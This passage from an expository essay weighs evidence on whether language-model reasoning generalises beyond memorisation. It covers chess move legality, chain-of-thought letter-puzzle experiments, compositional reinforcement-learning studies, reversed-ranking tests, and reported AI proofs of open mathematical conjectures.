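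Pleiss and colleagues consider the illegal moves their best evidence, because a player who has learned the rules should be able to apply them anywhere. But the rare positions also differ in other ways. The player to move is in check in 54 percent of them, compared with 0.4 percent of the familiar ones, and being in check rules out most moves. With moderate reasoning, GPT-5 made illegal moves in 21.9 percent of the rare positions with a check and only 0.9 percent of those without one. It had mostly failed to apply one rule, which matters so seldom in familiar positions that moving each piece in its usual way and ignoring checks is a good heuristic for normal openings. Checks don't explain all the illegal moves, though, because in positions without one, GPT-4o's rate still rose from 33 percent in intermediate positions to 52 percent in rare ones.

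The quality of the moves is harder to interpret because some positions are more difficult than others. Leela Chess Zero, a specialised network that learned by playing against itself, never made an illegal move, but its average loss per move also ranged from 3.9 to 53.7 across the three groups.

GPT-5 with moderate reasoning used more tokens on less familiar positions. Pleiss and colleagues divided the percentage reduction in cost, now counting each illegal move as 1,000, by the number of tokens:

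| Positions | Tokens used | Reduction in cost | Reduction per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 3,426 | 77.2% | 22.5 points |
| Intermediate | 11,800 | 85.3% | 7.2 points |
| Rare | 16,953 | 64.7% | 3.8 points |

They infer that reasoning mainly amplifies memorisation. The last column supports this only weakly, because no reduction can exceed 100 percent. Even perfect play on the rare positions would have given only 5.9 points per 1,000 tokens, still the lowest of the three. Measured in hundredths of a pawn, reasoning gained more than twice as much per token on rare positions as on familiar ones. It also raised the share of legal moves in rare positions from 35 to 88 percent. Recalling known positions can't explain this increase, because the researchers had placed the pieces at random.

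### Is chain of thought a mirage?

Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, trained small models from scratch on letter puzzles. One operation shifts every letter 13 places along the alphabet, so APPLE becomes NCCYR. The other moves the first letter to the end, so APPLE becomes PPLEA. Each problem combined two operations, and the model wrote the intermediate string before its answer.

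The models solved every problem of the kinds they had trained on. But when Zhao and colleagues trained a model on three of the four possible combinations and tested it on the fourth, such as moving the first letter twice, it got only 0.01 percent of the final answers right. Its intermediate string was still always correct. The researchers concluded that chain of thought reproduces patterns from training and becomes a "brittle mirage" beyond them.

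The mistake was a reasonable inference from the training data. In the three training combinations, whenever a move came first, a shift came second. A model that learned "after a move, shift" would fit all of this data and turn PPLEA into CCYRN instead of PLEAP. The experiment shows that the model learned a heuristic, but with only two operations, the training data contained little evidence that the steps were independent. Fine-tuning on data in which about 0.015 percent of the examples showed the missing combination quickly corrected the failure.

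Zhao and colleagues support their view with a theorem:

test loss ≤ training loss + 2BΔ + sampling error

Here B is the largest possible loss, and Δ measures how different the test problems are from the training problems, on a scale from 0 to 1. If no test problem could have occurred in training, Δ is 1, and the theorem only bounds the loss by something larger than 2B. That bound holds for any model, including one that adds perfectly and is tested on longer numbers than it was trained on. So although the theorem guarantees success on problems close to the training data, it does not predict failure on more distant ones.

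The software engineer Goedecke objected in a reply, *Is chain-of-thought AI reasoning a mirage?*, that a model with about 600,000 parameters is too small to reason. Zhao and colleagues have since found similar failures in models with up to 3 billion parameters, and in fine-tuned models with 8 and 14 billion. Goedecke also argued that applying fixed operations is computation, whereas reasoning means choosing between approaches and turning back from mistakes. This is a fair objection to the title of Zhao and colleagues' paper, but the test of rule use is whether a model can carry out a fixed procedure on new inputs. Finally, Goedecke objected that the paper doesn't compare models with people, who also do worse on unfamiliar problems.

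A later theoretical paper, *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (Liang, Yuan and Zhou, 2026), gives conditions under which a model should be able to combine steps it learned separately into a task it has never seen whole. For example, a model trained only on English to French and French to German might translate English into German. The paper proves that the error on the whole task is at most a constant times the sum of the errors on the steps. The proof assumes that each step, when it comes up in the task, resembles the model's training data, and that the text so far contains everything the next step needs. Zhao's missing combination breaks the first assumption, because the model had never seen a second move after a first one.

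Experiments with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, suggest that models also need practice at combining steps. *OMEGA* (2025) reports that a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model became good at separate mathematical skills, often solving more than 69 percent of the problems, but did not reliably combine them. Its accuracy stayed near zero on most problems that needed a new strategy. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) also reports that training on separate skills was not enough. By contrast, *Composition-RL* (2026) reports that including two-part problems in training raised an eight-billion-parameter model's accuracy on three-part problems from 46 to 74 percent. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) used puzzles such as making 29 from 3, 7 and 8 (3 × 7 + 8). After training,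 the models solved puzzles with more numbers than they had trained on, and with arrangements of operations they had not seen.

### Reasoning against familiar orderings

If reasoning only improved recall, it should help least when the right answer contradicts what a model has learned. Russin, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested this with rankings in *Geometric and algebraic inference in humans and neural networks*. A prompt might state that Delaware has more people than Ohio, and that Ohio has more than California. These statements imply that Delaware has more people than California, which is the reverse of the truth.

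The researchers first found signs that models answer in two ways. When models compared items from a familiar ranking, such as countries by population, they did better if the items were further apart. This is expected if they compare stored ranks, since distant ranks are easier to tell apart. When the prompt gave a new ranking of unfamiliar names, 15 of 18 models did worse on items further apart, which take more steps to connect. People showed the same two patterns.

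Russin and colleagues gave models familiar items in the usual or the reversed order. Without reasoning, models were more accurate on the usual order in 81 of 110 combinations of model and ranking. With more reasoning, accuracy on the reversed order rose in 98 of the 110.

They also changed the internal activity of one model, Qwen3-32B. Erasing the direction that encodes the familiar ranks lowered the model's accuracy on remembered rankings but not after reasoning. Switching off 32 attention heads that read the relevant statements in the prompt had nearly the opposite effect. The model therefore seems to have separate mechanisms for stored rankings and step-by-step inference, which is hard to reconcile with the view that reasoning is only a better way of retrieving. However, the procedure is simple and common in text, so the result doesn't show that the model could have invented it.

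Small transformers trained from scratch relied on stored ranks when a few rankings dominated their training data. When many conflicting rankings were about equally common, they learned to work from the prompt instead. At intermediate levels of variety, the same network did both well.

### Proofs that nobody had

Open problems in mathematics are a stronger test, because no training text contains their solutions. The local smoothing conjecture, from 1991, implies that a wave can focus very strongly only for a brief time. Mathematicians had proved the two-dimensional case in 2019. OpenAI's models proved it in every dimension on October 18, 2026, and had a version in the proof-checking language Lean the next day. *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题* (杨, 2026) describes the key to the proof as a newly constructed auxiliary differential equation.

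The proof also settles the Kakeya conjecture and Stein's restriction conjecture in every dimension, because both follow from local smoothing. Mathematicians did not prove the three-dimensional Kakeya conjecture until 2025. 杨 also reports that OpenAI's models disproved the exponential time hypothesis, a widely accepted assumption about how hard certain logic problems are. A model that repeated the prevailing view would have given the wrong answer.

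These results rule out retrieval of whole answers but leave open how far the models recombined known techniques. Some evidence comes from 372 results on open problems released earlier, on October 6. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer recognises a favourite trick in two of the models' solutions, which replaces a curved space with an object from a different field. He considers the two problems as far apart as possible and calls the solutions "deeply creative". The technique was in the literature, but its use on these problems was new. Human mathematicians often work this way too, so recombination on this scale is not a lesser kind of generalisation.

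Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, refers to clever new ideas in all 372 papers, but says mathematicians have yet to understand them. Until they do, it will be hard to tell a new idea from an unfamiliar combination of old ones. The published record is little help, since OpenAI released the prompts and a compressed summary of the attempts for only ten of the results, as Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) note in *On mass-produced math*. One could search the training data for each lemma, as researchers have done with the steps written by open models. A more direct test would be to remove all text about a particular technique from the training data, train a model on the rest, and see whether the model rediscovers the technique.

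The proofs are also relevant to the argument about compounding errors. A model that made a mistake on 1 percent of steps and never corrected itself would complete a 1,000-step proof about once in 23,000 attempts. To succeed half the time, it would need an error rate below 0.07 percent. Models that produce long correct proofs must therefore make very few mistakes or, more likely, find and fix many of them. Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that each of the October 6 results took 1 to 20 million tokens, which is enough for many failed attempts.

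Models can succeed in this way and still be unreliable on other tasks. The 372 results came from about 4,000 problems, a success rate of 9 percent, and leading models still miss some close variants of easy questions. Only one attempt at a proof needs to succeed, and a proof checker can reject the failures, whereas a model that adds numbers in one step has no chance to try again.

For the same reason, the proofs are little evidence about the half-billion-parameter model in Manchester, which had to give each answer without writing out any steps. It may well have relied on similar training examples, even though much larger models, given millions of tokens, do not depend on stored answers. A fairer comparison would be with the same small model trained to write out its steps. If its accuracy then kept rising beyond 2,000 examples per operation, asking for the answer in one step would have caused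 at least part of the earlier decline.
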